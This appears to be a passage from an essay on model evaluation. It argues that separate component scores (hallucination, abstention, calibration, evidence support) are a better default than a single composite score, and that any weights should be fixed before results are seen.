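A single score makes models easy to compare and can improve developers' incentives. If developers can choose which of ten figures to advertise, they will choose the most flattering. For example, MiniCPM5-1B's developers could advertise its low hallucination rate and leave out how rarely it answers. A composite score that includes both makes selective reporting harder and gives developers a reason to work on their models' weaknesses.

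In a single score, a strength in one component can offset a dangerous weakness in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 often declines to answer, but its stated confidence is a mediocre guide to which of its answers are right. GPT-5.4 mini makes many more false assertions, but its confidence is a slightly better guide. Şenol and colleagues say that neither kind of model is strictly better and recommend publishing the components alongside the total. Baxi likewise regards the index as a diagnostic tool, not a basis for ranking models.

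Users who can't accept a weakness in any component can set a minimum for each one, much as Hales's gates do. With a minimum of 0.65, Model B in the first example passes, but Model A fails on evidence support and stability, even though it leads when avoiding fabrication has most of the weight. The minimum is also a value judgement, but it is easier to see than a weight inside a formula.

Separate scores are therefore a better default than a single score. A single score makes sense for a specific use in which people can estimate how much harm each kind of failure would do. The score's designers should then set the weights before they see any results, and show how the ranking of models changes under other reasonable weights.
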